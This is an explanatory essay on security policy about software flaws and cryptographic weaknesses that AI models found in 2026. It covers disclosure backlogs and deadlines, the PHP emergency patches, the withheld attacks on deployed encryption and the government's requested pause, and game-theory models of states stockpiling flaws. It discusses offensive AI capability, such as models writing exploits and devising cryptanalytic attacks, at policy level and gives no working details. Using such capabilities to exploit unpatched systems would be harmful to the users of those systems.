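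Discovery used to be the slow step, but now it is checking that a flaw is real, writing a fix that doesn't break anything, and getting people to install it. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, already flooded with worthless AI-written bug reports from other people, have asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws, at a time when volunteers had patched 97.

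Many flaws have not reached the maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862, partly because there were too few staff to handle the rest. Some of the unsent ones are duplicates or were already known. About 28,000 more candidates had gone to neither an outside firm nor a maintainer.

Anthropic therefore holds thousands of secret flaws in widely used software, while Healey's estimate for the NSA was dozens. The comparison is unfair in some ways. The NSA presumably kept flaws it could use and built exploits for them, whereas most of Anthropic's have no exploit and many are minor. Anthropic also wants its stock to shrink. But the list would be dangerous if stolen, whatever its purpose, because a thief with a capable model could write the missing exploits.

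Thieves have stolen such lists before. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws in 2013 and that the company had not told the public. In 2015 Mozilla announced that an intruder had read private reports in its bug tracker and used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users. Today AI companies, the security firms that check their findings, software makers and hundreds of volunteers hold copies of such information. Without hacking anything, ProPublica's reporters learned how many flaws one Microsoft team had found and when it planned to fix them.

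Anthropic lets outsiders measure its secret stock of flaws without seeing the details. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a fingerprint made with a hash function. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can later check that the published details match it. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Its accuracy depends on the company's record-keeping, and Garrity (2026), who follows Glasswing for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had not updated it from its launch in May until late August.

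The US government could keep a similar list of the flaws it retains. Congress would then know how many there were and how long the agencies had held each one. The only published appendix to the equities report left out this information. The agencies would probably object to disclosing even the number of flaws.

### Deadlines nobody can meet

Glasswing's partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, so a company outside it that used the same faulty component would not have heard about the flaw. Tech Brew quotes Anthropic as saying that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. Anthropic later let partners share their findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Critics still objected that a few dozen large organisations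 had the model and everyone else depended on them to share what they found.

Anthropic's rule for flaws it finds in other people's software has been coordinated disclosure with a 90-day deadline. The deadline worked well when Google used it on a smaller number of flaws. By July 2025, Google Project Zero's (2019) running count showed that software makers had fixed the flaws in 95.5% of its 2,131 reports in time.

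Anthropic's record is far worse than Project Zero's. It had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and by November all of those reports were more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% would still have been open, unless many were duplicates. Most of Project Zero's reports go to large companies with security staff, and many of Anthropic's go to volunteers, so the gap probably has more to do with who receives the reports than with who sends them.

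Anthropic did not enforce its deadline either. In June VulnCheck noticed that some flaws had passed the deadline with no details published. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days. That spared users from the publication of flaws they could not patch, but it also showed maintainers that the deadline was negotiable.

In November 2026, Anthropic and Google Project Zero both concluded that 90 days is too long to give software makers to fix a flaw, even though many makers are missing Anthropic's existing deadline. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It argues in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It already sees more rediscovery, so it no longer expects a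 flaw to stay private for 90 days. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave makers 90 days to release a patch and users 30 more to install it before the details came out. Silvanovich announced a replacement because AI has made that timetable too slow. Project Zero's researchers now find several flaws a week in products where they once found a few a year, and negotiating over each one takes too much of their time.

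A shorter deadline makes sense if the maker is slow because it has other priorities. It helps much less when the maker is three volunteers who already work on security fixes every evening, and publishing their unfixed flaws would mainly help attackers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes some allowance for this. The company will agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, will include a suggested patch where it can, and may give 14 more days to a maker that is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

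Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about what to do after a patch is out. Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full details, to give users time to install the patch. Silvanovich thinks such a wait creates "a false sense of secrecy", because attackers can get the details from the patch. She is probably right about attackers with good models. The wait still helps against attackers without them, but there will be fewer of these as capable models get cheaper.

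OpenAI sets no deadline for publishing flaws. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that the company reports flaws privately to the software's maker and usually publishes only with the maker's consent, unless attackers are using the flaw or the maker is not acting. The company may also tell government bodies, in some circumstances instead of the maker. A cooperative but slow maker could therefore keep a flaw secret for as long as it liked. OpenAI wrote the policy in September 2025 and expected to change it as AI took over more of the work.

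Google Project Zero has also tried publishing limited information early in the process. Since July 2025, its public page, *Reporting Transparency*, has listed the maker, product and dates for each report, but nothing about the flaw. Customers can see that a fix is due. The listing helps attackers very little when the product is as large as macOS, but it would help them more if the product were small.

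### What happened with PHP

In October 2026, a coordinated fix went wrong in public for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP and reported the flaws. The project released emergency patches on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, Wikipedia's operator the Wikimedia Foundation, and others temporarily limited access to their websites. By 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left unpatched as decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

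Attacks on the decoys show that attackers had a working method within five days of the patch, compared with the four weeks between EternalBlue's leak and WannaCry. The PHP attackers also had no finished government tool to copy. But no disaster followed in those five days, perhaps partly because website owners acted quickly. They could do so because the warning named the affected software, and anyone who runs a website can restrict access to it. Those who restricted access accepted a definite loss for a few days to avoid a possible larger one.

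PHP also shows why it is hard to keep a flaw secret during a repair. The more websites depend on a product, the more people have to prepare for the patch, and any of them can leak the secret. An agency that retains a flaw can keep it within a small team because it isn't trying to fix it.

### Gold Eagle

The figures from Anthropic and Microsoft support the doubts that experts raised with Geller about Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse. The backlog is in writing and installing fixes, and a clearinghouse does neither. It can collect reports, merge duplicates and rank them by danger, which would help a power company with a small staff and 600 patches to test, or a volunteer who gets five reports of one bug from five companies' models. Money for maintainers would help more. Anthropic supports an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps them process reports, but the patch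 counts don't yet show much effect.

If companies report their unpatched flaws to Gold Eagle, its list will be one of the most valuable in the world, and broader than the EU list that security specialists objected to in 2023. Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by accepting reports only after a patch exists and ranking those, which the experts thought it could do.

The government's existing public list of flaws, the National Vulnerability Database, also has trouble keeping up. Many organisations use it to decide what to patch, and in August NIST asked for advice on modernising it. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes and argued that AI-driven threats are outpacing the old ways of managing flaws.

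### Fewer flaws for governments, or more?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, has argued that AI could leave governments with too few flaws to exploit. Police and spies buy hacking tools when encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone, and those tools need unpatched flaws. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) explains his argument that technology companies can now search their own code continuously and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The supply of usable flaws would then shrink even if encryption did not improve.

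Firefox and Microsoft's July patches are early evidence for this. Anthropic also reports that many Glasswing partners check new code with the model before releasing it, which would keep some flaws from reaching users.

Agencies can also use the same models. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has used Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws in government systems. A model finds flaws equally well whether they will be patched or exploited. An agency that once found a handful of useful flaws a year might find hundreds, and thousands of flaws in open-source software already need patches.

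AI could raise or lower the number of usable flaws an agency holds. In the long run, that number is roughly how many it finds each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. An agency that finds ten a year, each lasting 6.9 years (the average in RAND's study of private exploits), holds about 69. If AI lets it find a hundred a year but makers fix them in an average of six months, it holds 50. If they take a year, it holds 100. The break-even point is about eight months. Microsoft's SharePoint team was planning to fix its important flaws faster than that, but many open-source projects seem unlikely to.

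Targets also differ from the average. Phones and browsers come from rich companies and update themselves, so flaws in them will probably become scarce and expensive. Old routers, hospital equipment and abandoned software will stay vulnerable for years. An agency might have more flaws than ever and still be unable to open the phone it needs to. If no company can sell the FBI a way into the next locked iPhone, as one did after the San Bernardino shooting, the bureau will have good reason to go back to court.

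## What was withheld when AI found weaknesses in deployed encryption?

In 2026 AI models began to find mathematical weaknesses in encryption algorithms as well as flaws in programs. Anthropic published some of these weaknesses in full because the algorithms were either not in use or in no practical danger. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld others, which affect encryption that now protects the internet and which prompted the government's December warning.

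### What Anthropic published

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview devised. One was on HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Experts had examined HAWK for two years, through two rounds of NIST's competition. In 60 hours the model found a better attack than any of theirs, which effectively halves HAWK's key length. Cryptographers had thought breaking the smallest version would take 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack takes 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the intended strength, and HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

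The other attack was on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used shared-key cipher. The version Anthropic studied normally scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The model's attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. It is still no danger to anyone, because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, and Coppersmith had considered even 2⁴⁷ infeasible for DES.

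Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing, so any company with a comparable model could afford to run such a search many times. The Anthropic researchers who ran the work were not specialists. The model found the attack on AES in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. Anthropic expects that cryptographers will soon have a backlog of results to check, as software maintainers already do.

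Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the work to US officials and other companies. It then published both papers, working code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. It could do this safely because nobody uses HAWK and the attack on AES doesn't reach the full cipher. The company closed with the harder question of how researchers should react if a model broke something people rely on, which it thought universities, governments and companies should answer together. It also wrote that these were the strongest attacks it had found so far. If that was exactly right, it didn't find the weaknesses it is now withholding until after July.

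The next results came closer to real systems. Most of the new post-quantum standards rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November Anthropic privately shared new findings about lattices with several cryptographers, and on 30 November it published them. The same day the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members had come together to advise on disclosing a break, posted its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

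The group found no practical break. Anthropic's attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Even with one, breaking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. But if NIST scaled up the standards to strengthen them, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. The group expected others to improve the attack soon and could not say whether the improvements would ever matter in practice. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and combining algorithms based on different mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a review for the security company Trail of Bits, also concluded that the findings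 do not break lattice cryptography. The papers are public, so readers can check both conclusions against them.

### From summer to December

Most of what the public knows about the other discoveries before December comes from two articles published on 6 December. VandeHei's Axios article names no sources. The Reuters article, which also appeared on Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two anonymous sources.

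According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and a NIST centre for AI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all three did, but Reuters' sources said they had.

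| 2026 | What happened | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Talks begin between the companies and the administration | VandeHei, no named sources |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes its HAWK and AES results | On the record |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One anonymous source |
| 27 October | NIST publishes a timetable running to 2035 | On the record |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a standstill | Two anonymous sources |
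| By 30 November | OpenAI pauses too | Press reports, anonymous sources |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers | On the record |
| 2 December | The NSA issues an urgent notice and joins a calmer one | On the record |
| 3 December | NIST tells organisations to hurry | On the record |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI make a joint statement | On the record |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA has proposed rules for the research | Two anonymous sources |

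The pause probably happened, since several news organisations have reported it, but they may have spoken to the same people. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause. The pause's scope is also unclear. Anthropic published its lattice papers about a month or more after its own pause reportedly began, so it may have finished that work earlier or had permission to release it.

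The October timetable shows how the secrecy harmed people who were trying to plan. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to retiring the older algorithms. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), federal bodies have milestones in 2030 and 2031, and NIST will not allow the old algorithms after 2035. If VandeHei is right, a centre inside NIST already knew about the companies' progress. The staff who set these dates may not have known, or may have been unable to change them without revealing the secret. Five weeks later NIST said it would replace the timetable with a faster one. The delay was short, but anyone who set a budget in November was using dates that part of the government had reason to doubt.

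### Two notices on one day

On 2 December the NSA issued two notices with very different tones. In one, the NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which carry the government's most sensitive information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use and that these, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". In the other, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, praised American leadership in technology and judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

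The two notices differ partly because they had different audiences. Recorded traffic is a bigger worry for a military network, whose secrets may still matter in twenty years, than for ordinary people, most of whose messages will be worthless by then. The NSA also had its own deadline on 1 January, under its list of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But anyone could read both notices, and the calmer one was worded loosely enough to fit a threat that was immediate but narrow, or widespread but a year away.

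NIST issued its own statement late on 3 December, saying it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in the post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that this seems to refer to the published lattice work, not the private disclosures. NIST also said it was reviewing how long the older standards would remain adequate, but it named none of them as broken. It did not link to the statement from its home page.

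On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries the Financial Times had reported two days earlier. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, do not affect the post-quantum standards, and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They also did not name the algorithms or say how much computing power an attack would take, so outsiders cannot judge how soon one might be affordable.

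The companies' and the government's accounts do not independently confirm each other. Officials wrote that they had reached their assessment in consultation with the companies, and the companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The nearest thing to a second opinion came from GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, notes that the NSA had briefed the centre. The Cryptography Incident Review Group could judge the lattice papers in public because Anthropic had published them, but it has issued no such verdict on the other findings.

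### What outsiders made of it

No official body has said which algorithms have the weaknesses. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He said his company had received a briefing but he could not give details. Soghoian reports that Valsorda suspected widely used elliptic curves, and that Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that one of them was broken in the cryptographer's sense. Apart from Prince, they were all working from public documents or hearsay, and all of the guesses could be wrong.

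Reuters reported that after the vague warning, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their own plans. Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, wrote that people were reading too much into the notices, which set a strategic priority rather than announcing an emergency. For *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) spoke to experts who had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

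Some of the confusion came from the timing. On Monday the news was that AI had found an attack on the mathematics behind the new algorithms, and on Wednesday the government told people to adopt those algorithms at once. Someone who read only the headlines could reasonably have thought the advice made no sense. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) separated the two stories in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They called the lattice result theoretical and advised ordinary users to keep their software up to date, which is about all most people can do.

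An organisation with thousands of systems has a harder job. The NSA advised its audience to list everything that relies on cryptography, assess the risk and start with the worst. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the guidance also told operators to remove several methods that the government has not approved, including some that websites commonly use. But a hospital that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't rank its systems by risk, and may spend its first year on the wrong ones. Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade will cost more than a planned one and temporarily take important systems offline.

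### Who should control the research?

According to Reuters, the NSA has sent the companies draft rules. Under the draft, people doing sensitive cryptography work with AI would need US security clearances. The companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them or how many companies they would cover. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict the use and export of strong encryption.

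OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast broadcast on 6 December that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how companies do it and who sees the results. There is a good case for this, because companies answer to their investors, and a published attack can hurt people in every country who never agreed to the risk. The officials' fear of Chinese theft is also reasonable, since the companies handle their own security and results that nobody has produced cannot be stolen.

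In their joint statement, published a day before the podcast, the two companies leaned the other way. They argued that they test their models' skill at cryptography because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* by Goldwasser (2026), who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the theory of cryptography. She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a threat to systems in use, especially when people need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because she thinks that would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. If the reports of a pause are right, Anthropic and OpenAI were citing an argument against a policy they were obeying. Goldwasser's article states that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.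 This gives her a commercial interest in the field, though many cryptographers without one would agree with her.

Soghoian argues that the policy can't work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", he told Reuters, because foreign AI companies would do whatever research Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. That calculation is probably too simple, since nobody has published a comparison of the two countries' models at cryptanalysis, and a general lead may not carry over. But the companies don't expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the middle of 2027, so a 90-day lead would run out long before then.

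The pause also seems to treat all cryptography research alike, which is hard to justify. Officials have already told everyone to abandon the older public-key algorithms, so another attack on one of those would add urgency but would not change the advice. An attack on their replacements would change it a great deal, and defenders would benefit from hearing of it early because more systems depend on the replacements every month. Cryptographers had studied HAWK for two years before a model found its weakness in 60 hours. A rule that let companies keep testing the replacements would protect the public better than one that stopped all cryptography research, although a company could not always tell in advance which algorithms a new idea would help attack.

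The clearance rule has a similar problem. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it. Anthropic's researchers wrote in July that they were reaching the limits of their knowledge and needed a month to check a single attack. With fewer people allowed to check the work, the NSA and the companies are more likely to accept a wrong result or miss the importance of a correct one.

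### When to wait, and what counts as a break

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, was mainly concerned with the rumours before Anthropic published its lattice papers. On 26 November the journal Nature speculated about a devastating breakthrough, and a cryptic post on X sent people to the review group's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Many readers took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel thinks everybody should have waited for the papers, and that hype about AI is at odds with sober communication about security.

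She is right about that episode. The secret had to last only two weeks, and the papers turned out to be much less alarming than the gossip. Asking cryptographers for the same patience over the withheld weaknesses is harder, because nobody has given a date for publishing them. Without a date, cryptographers are being asked to trust the people who have read the unpublished work.

*Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), written on 30 November without inside knowledge, separates results that astonish cryptographers from results that let somebody read real messages. Designers leave a margin because they expect the first kind, such as the AES attack, which is a real advance but threatens nobody. The withheld weaknesses may fall somewhere between the two, since VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they could with enough computing power. If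 so, the price of that computing power is the most useful fact the public doesn't have, because an attack that costs a million dollars rather than a billion is a problem for banks and not only for governments and their targets.

Schneier (2026) also had doubts about the remedy. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, he was surprised by the agency's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. A few days earlier he had ranked lattice algorithms as easier targets for AI than RSA, since mathematicians have had much less time to study them. The same worry is behind the review group's advice to combine an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

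### What the companies stood to gain

Publicity is the most obvious motive. A company that has found a hole in the internet's encryption has a strong advertisement for its next model, and if it withholds the details, no critic can argue that the result is weaker than it sounds. However, publishing would have been better advertising, because whoever first published a practical break of a major standard would be famous for decades. The companies also confirmed their role only after a newspaper had reported it. They did benefit from a vague claim with official backing, as they would have whether or not they were acting in good faith.

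Rivalry makes silence harder to keep. Each company knew, at least by the end, that the other had found something, and either could have lost the credit by waiting. A joint statement removes that pressure, because neither can then announce first without obviously breaking faith with the other. Rivalry also makes it harder to pause. A company loses little by stopping if its competitors stop too, which may be why it matters that VandeHei wasn't sure they all had. Strict rules could also suit the largest companies, which can afford cleared staff and secure buildings when a smaller competitor can't, although there is no evidence that any of them has asked for such rules.

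Fear of blame would have led the companies to do what they did. Victims would have blamed them if they had published the method and a criminal had used it, and would have had a stronger complaint if they had told nobody and somebody else had used it. Because they reported to the government and urged everyone to upgrade, they can answer both complaints. Unlike their customers, they also know which algorithms are weak and can replace those first in their own systems. Paoletto lists eight companies that endorsed the government's advice on 2 December, including Cloudflare, which had received a briefing. It isn't known how many of the others were briefed, or how many hospitals and small banks were.

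The companies' dependence on the government is probably the strongest influence. Officials had already blocked an Anthropic model for part of June. VandeHei reports, again without naming a source, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models before release, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Such a company will think hard before refusing a request to pause, so "request" may be too gentle a word. It also has reason to praise the officials in public, which makes its praise a little less credible. VandeHei called the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking". He may be right, but outsiders can't check while the rules and the requests stay private.

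### DES again, with a warning

Users in 2026 have to give up algorithms without learning what is wrong with them, much as DES users had to accept a cipher without learning the reasons for its design. Both times the secrecy made people suspect the NSA, and Soghoian now asks whether the agency found the weaknesses first. The British official's remark that the discovery is new does not settle this, because someone who works with codebreakers would presumably say the same either way.

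But the public is better off than it was in 1977, because this time the government has said that a weakness exists and has pointed to replacements with public designs, which NIST chose in an open competition. In that respect the closest precedent is SHA-0, though its repair was a one-bit change and this repair involves most of the internet.

The obvious fear about a replacement that the NSA recommends is that the NSA can break it. Anthropic's lattice papers give the public some independent reason to think the agency can't. Anthropic attacked the mathematics of the new standards with one of the best models in the world, published what it found, and let cryptographers outside the government judge it.

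The companies could bring a little of the same openness to the withheld findings with almost no downside. The joint statement did not include a fingerprint like those Anthropic publishes for its secret software flaws. If the companies published fingerprints of their cryptographic write-ups now, anyone could later confirm what they knew in December 2026. If the NSA had found the same weaknesses earlier, it could do the same with its own papers, though it would have little wish to.

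## When does keeping an AI-found flaw secret leave the public safer?

A state that keeps a flaw secret accepts the risk in exchange for intelligence that may benefit its citizens. An AI company gets no intelligence, so its only good reason for secrecy is that disclosure would do more harm. The arguments for secrecy therefore come mainly from people who have worked for intelligence agencies, and only some of those arguments apply to companies.

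### Breaking into one phone

Some governments want companies to build a way around encryption into their products. *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014) proposed that American police instead break into a suspect's device through flaws that already exist. The wrong people can use features built for eavesdropping. In 2004 and 2005, somebody used the wiretapping feature in a Greek mobile network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

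Using existing flaws is attractive because building a weakness into a product adds a new danger, but that doesn't justify keeping the flaws secret. Bellovin and colleagues wanted police to report each flaw to the maker as soon as they obtained it, and expected police to get enough use out of it before everyone had installed the patch.

Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, estimate in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016) that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a new flaw. They argue that hacking has replaced methods that put informants' lives at risk, and that an agency that can't hack its chosen targets will collect everybody's messages instead. On this view, keeping a flaw secret can protect innocent people's privacy.

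Outsiders can't test how much the intelligence is worth. Ultra shows that reading an enemy's messages can shorten a war, but its code-breakers exploited a machine that Allied civilians did not use. Aitel and Tait argue that disclosure does little for defence because most breaches in the United States don't involve zero-days. That fact also weakens their case for withholding, as Joyce's similar remark weakened his.

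### What a patch gives away

Aitel and Tait call the usual compromise, in which an agency uses a flaw briefly and then reports it, "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". A careful target records its network traffic. Once a patch comes out, along with a description of what the attack looks like, the target can search its recordings for signs of the attack. The search may uncover spying programs that the agency planted long before, and the agency may not find out which ones it has lost until much later. Rivals can also learn a technique from the patch and use it elsewhere.

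Reporting a poor flaw can also lead people to the part of the program that contains a very good one. In a 2016 debate, covered in The CyberWire's *The vulnerabilities equity program disputed questions*, Aitel said the two often sit right next to each other. He complained that "nobody is asking for a math equities process", although mathematical knowledge can be as sensitive as a bug. The NSA's proposal to see AI companies' cryptographic findings first is a step towards such a process.

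Even a report to the maker can leak. Aitel and Tait wrote that Microsoft passed the flaws it received to a team in India that the Indian or Chinese government could penetrate. AI companies run the same risk, since they send thousands of reports to people whose security they know little about.

These costs are real, but an agency can avoid some of them by reporting a flaw before using it, because there is then no traffic from its use to search. Once the agency uses the flaw, it can't count on secrecy to protect its techniques. Buckeye, a Chinese group, probably rebuilt an NSA tool from recorded traffic without waiting for a patch.

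Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replied that the government's review is supposed to weigh other interests too. American law already limits what spies may collect about Americans, even when they miss intelligence as a result, and an unfixed flaw in common software also affects Americans. The article's original example of a secret flaw that others had exploited was one used in Stuxnet. In *The Tech Does Not Support the VEP* (2016), on his blog CyberSecPolitics, Aitel objected that Microsoft had patched that flaw before Stuxnet's makers added it.

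Just Security corrected the article and substituted another Stuxnet flaw, in how Windows handles shortcuts, saying researchers had revealed in June 2010 that others were exploiting it. That example is also weak, because the researchers had found Stuxnet itself. Symantec later found a better one, a criminal program from 2008 that used the same flaw.

Aitel and Tait's most important factual claim was that there was no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese agencies were using the same zero-days as American ones. That was a fair description of the public evidence in August 2016, but two Chinese groups were already using copies of NSA-linked tools. Aitel and Tait also thought that almost no one outside intelligence agencies and a few companies had the skill to build reliable exploits, but by April 2026 Joyce (2026) was warning in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that "zero-day exploit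 development has gone exponential".

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. This makes it harder to believe that "nobody but us" could find such flaws, though it doesn't prove that those models would have found them unaided, because reproducing a published finding is easier than making it.

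Aitel wrote on his blog, CyberSecPolitics (2020), that if China has practically unlimited ways to attack Microsoft Word, it changes little for the United States to give up one of its own. He and Tait had earlier conceded that the case for disclosure would be stronger if the NSA reported hundreds of flaws at a time.

AI has since made such numbers normal. Microsoft fixed about 972 flaws in September 2026, according to Schneier on Security (2026). Schneier expects the monthly number to keep rising for a while, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find. If he is right, flaws will eventually be scarce enough for each patch to matter.

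### If rivals keep theirs

Aitel and Tait also stress that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea will never accept limits like the American ones. In their 2010 paper *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia used game theory to work out what two rival states would do if each considered only its own interests.

In this model, two states use the same software, and either may find a flaw in it. A state that finds the flaw can report it or stockpile it. If it reports the flaw, the maker fixes it for both states and each scores 0. If it stockpiles a flaw that its rival hasn't found, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. Each also loses δ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the harm criminals do through the unfixed flaw. If both stockpile the flaw, their advantages cancel out and each loses only δ. A state that finds the flaw doesn't know whether its rival has already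 found it.

With evenly matched states and δ set at 0.2, the model's equations give these average scores, with state A's first:

| | B reports | B stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| **A stockpiles** | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

States A and B each do better by stockpiling, whatever the other does. So both stockpile and score −0.2, although each would have scored 0 if both had reported. Moore and colleagues found that mutual reporting is stable only in the extreme case where δ equals 1.

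However, a rival's stockpiling doesn't by itself justify doing the same. When δ is above one third, an evenly matched state does better by reporting the flaw even if its rival never would, because it loses less from its rival's advantage than from leaving its own citizens open to criminals. A country that runs its banks and hospitals on the same software as everyone else probably has a high δ, and Moore and colleagues suspected that military commanders underestimate it.

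The result also depends on *r*, the chance that the second state ever finds the same flaw. The equations imply that evenly matched states both stockpile only while δ is below (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). At an *r* of 10%, which Moore and colleagues took from Ozment's Microsoft study, that limit is 0.82, so they expected states to stockpile Windows flaws aggressively. At 50% the limit is 0.33, and at 90% it is 0.05. If AI makes it likely that a rival will find the same flaw, even a selfish state should report more of what it finds.

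The other game lets the states attack, and if both have a flaw, whichever uses it first wins. The state more likely to strike first always chooses to attack, however far behind it is technically. Mutual reporting is never stable in this game, but the game leaves out the harm that criminals do.

Moore and colleagues called the aggressive outcomes a sign of how hard the problem is, and said they weren't recommending them. In their games, there are only two countries, makers fix reported flaws at once, and attacks always succeed without retaliation. Slower patching would make reporting less attractive, but having more countries looking for flaws would probably make it more attractive, because someone else would be more likely to find each one.

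The first game does suggest that two rivals should agree to fix any flaw they have both stockpiled, since it gives neither an advantage and exposes both to criminals. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a system for finding such matches without revealing the rest of anyone's stock. Each state submits scrambled identifiers for its flaws, as bug bounty programmes could too, and the system looks for matches. For this to work, states would have to describe the same flaw in the same way and trust the system with at least the size of their stocks.

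### Fifty flaws

A flaw stays secret for a year only if nobody else finds it and the holder doesn't lose it. Let *r* now be the chance that somebody else finds it within a year, and *l* the chance that it leaks within a year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of exposure within a year is

*E* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *l*)

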